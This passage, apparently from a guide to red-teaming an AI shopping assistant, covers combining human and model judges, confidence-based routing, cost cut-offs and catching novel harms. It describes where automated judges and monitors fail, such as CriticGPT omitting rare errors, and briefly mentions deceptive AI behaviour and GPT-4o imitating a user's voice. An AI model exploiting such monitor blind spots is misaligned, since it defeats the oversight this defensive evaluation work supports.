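Separate judgements take the most time. The 58 hours in the table are based on the person and the model disagreeing on a quarter of the reports, roughly the rate in the test that UK AISI describes. A person and a model make a better pair than two models because their errors are less correlated (0.41 compared with 0.60 in the study by Shi and colleagues). Even so, people and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions in that study. When both give the same wrong verdict, there is no dispute to escalate, so the specialist should also see a few cases on which the person and the model agree.

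A cheaper version sends people only the cases on which the model is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. The model checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the same answer. People decided the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence:

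| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

People and the model together did better at checking than either alone, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. At the raters' average speed, with five or six ratings per sentence, that would take about 60 hours instead of about 420. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which ones worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new batch.

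The gain depended on what the raters saw. Showing them the model's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too heavily on the model, much as the students testing the shopping assistant tended to keep the detector's labels. Showing only search results and quotations helped without causing overreliance, but the benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice. By then, showing the verdict made them less accurate. A red team should therefore retest its checking tools after its checkers have gained experience.

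Shi and colleagues used similar rules on harder safety questions and found no average gain. Their models' stated confidence was a mediocre guide to errors. One model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, and the other did so 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A team can measure this on its own reports before letting a model decide which ones people see.

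### Severe failures and new kinds of harm

A filter's cut-off should depend on how much money catching the failure would save. With the shop's costs, a report of a minor fault that would save $50 and has a 30% chance of being valid isn't worth checking, because the expected saving is $15 and the expected cost is $24. If dangerous advice from the assistant about a camping stove could cost $5,000, a report of it is worth checking even at a 2% chance, because the expected saving is $100 and the expected cost is about $30. The shop could send every report of possible injury to a person and use the filter only for the rest.

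Experts disagree most about serious cases, so at least two people should judge these separately. Averaging their ratings would hide cases where one expert sees a grave danger and another sees none. The team should record each opinion and have a named person make the decision and write down the reasons for later checkers to use.

People may be especially useful for judging deception. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people were right and the model was wrong on a relatively large share of the questions about deceptive AI behaviour. Two rules for choosing between the human and model answers missed many of the same human corrections.

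Automated judges are also weak on new kinds of harm, because they compare replies with the harms in their instructions or training examples. McAleese and colleagues saw this in CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. When GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a judge that read only the transcript would have missed the imitation.

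To catch such failures, the shop could have people read a random sample of conversations without a checklist, including some that the judge passed. Testers also need a way to report something strange that fits no category, and those reports should bypass the filter. When people confirm a new kind of failure, the team can add it to the judge's instructions and run the judge again on stored conversations, since some that were earlier marked harmless may contain it too.
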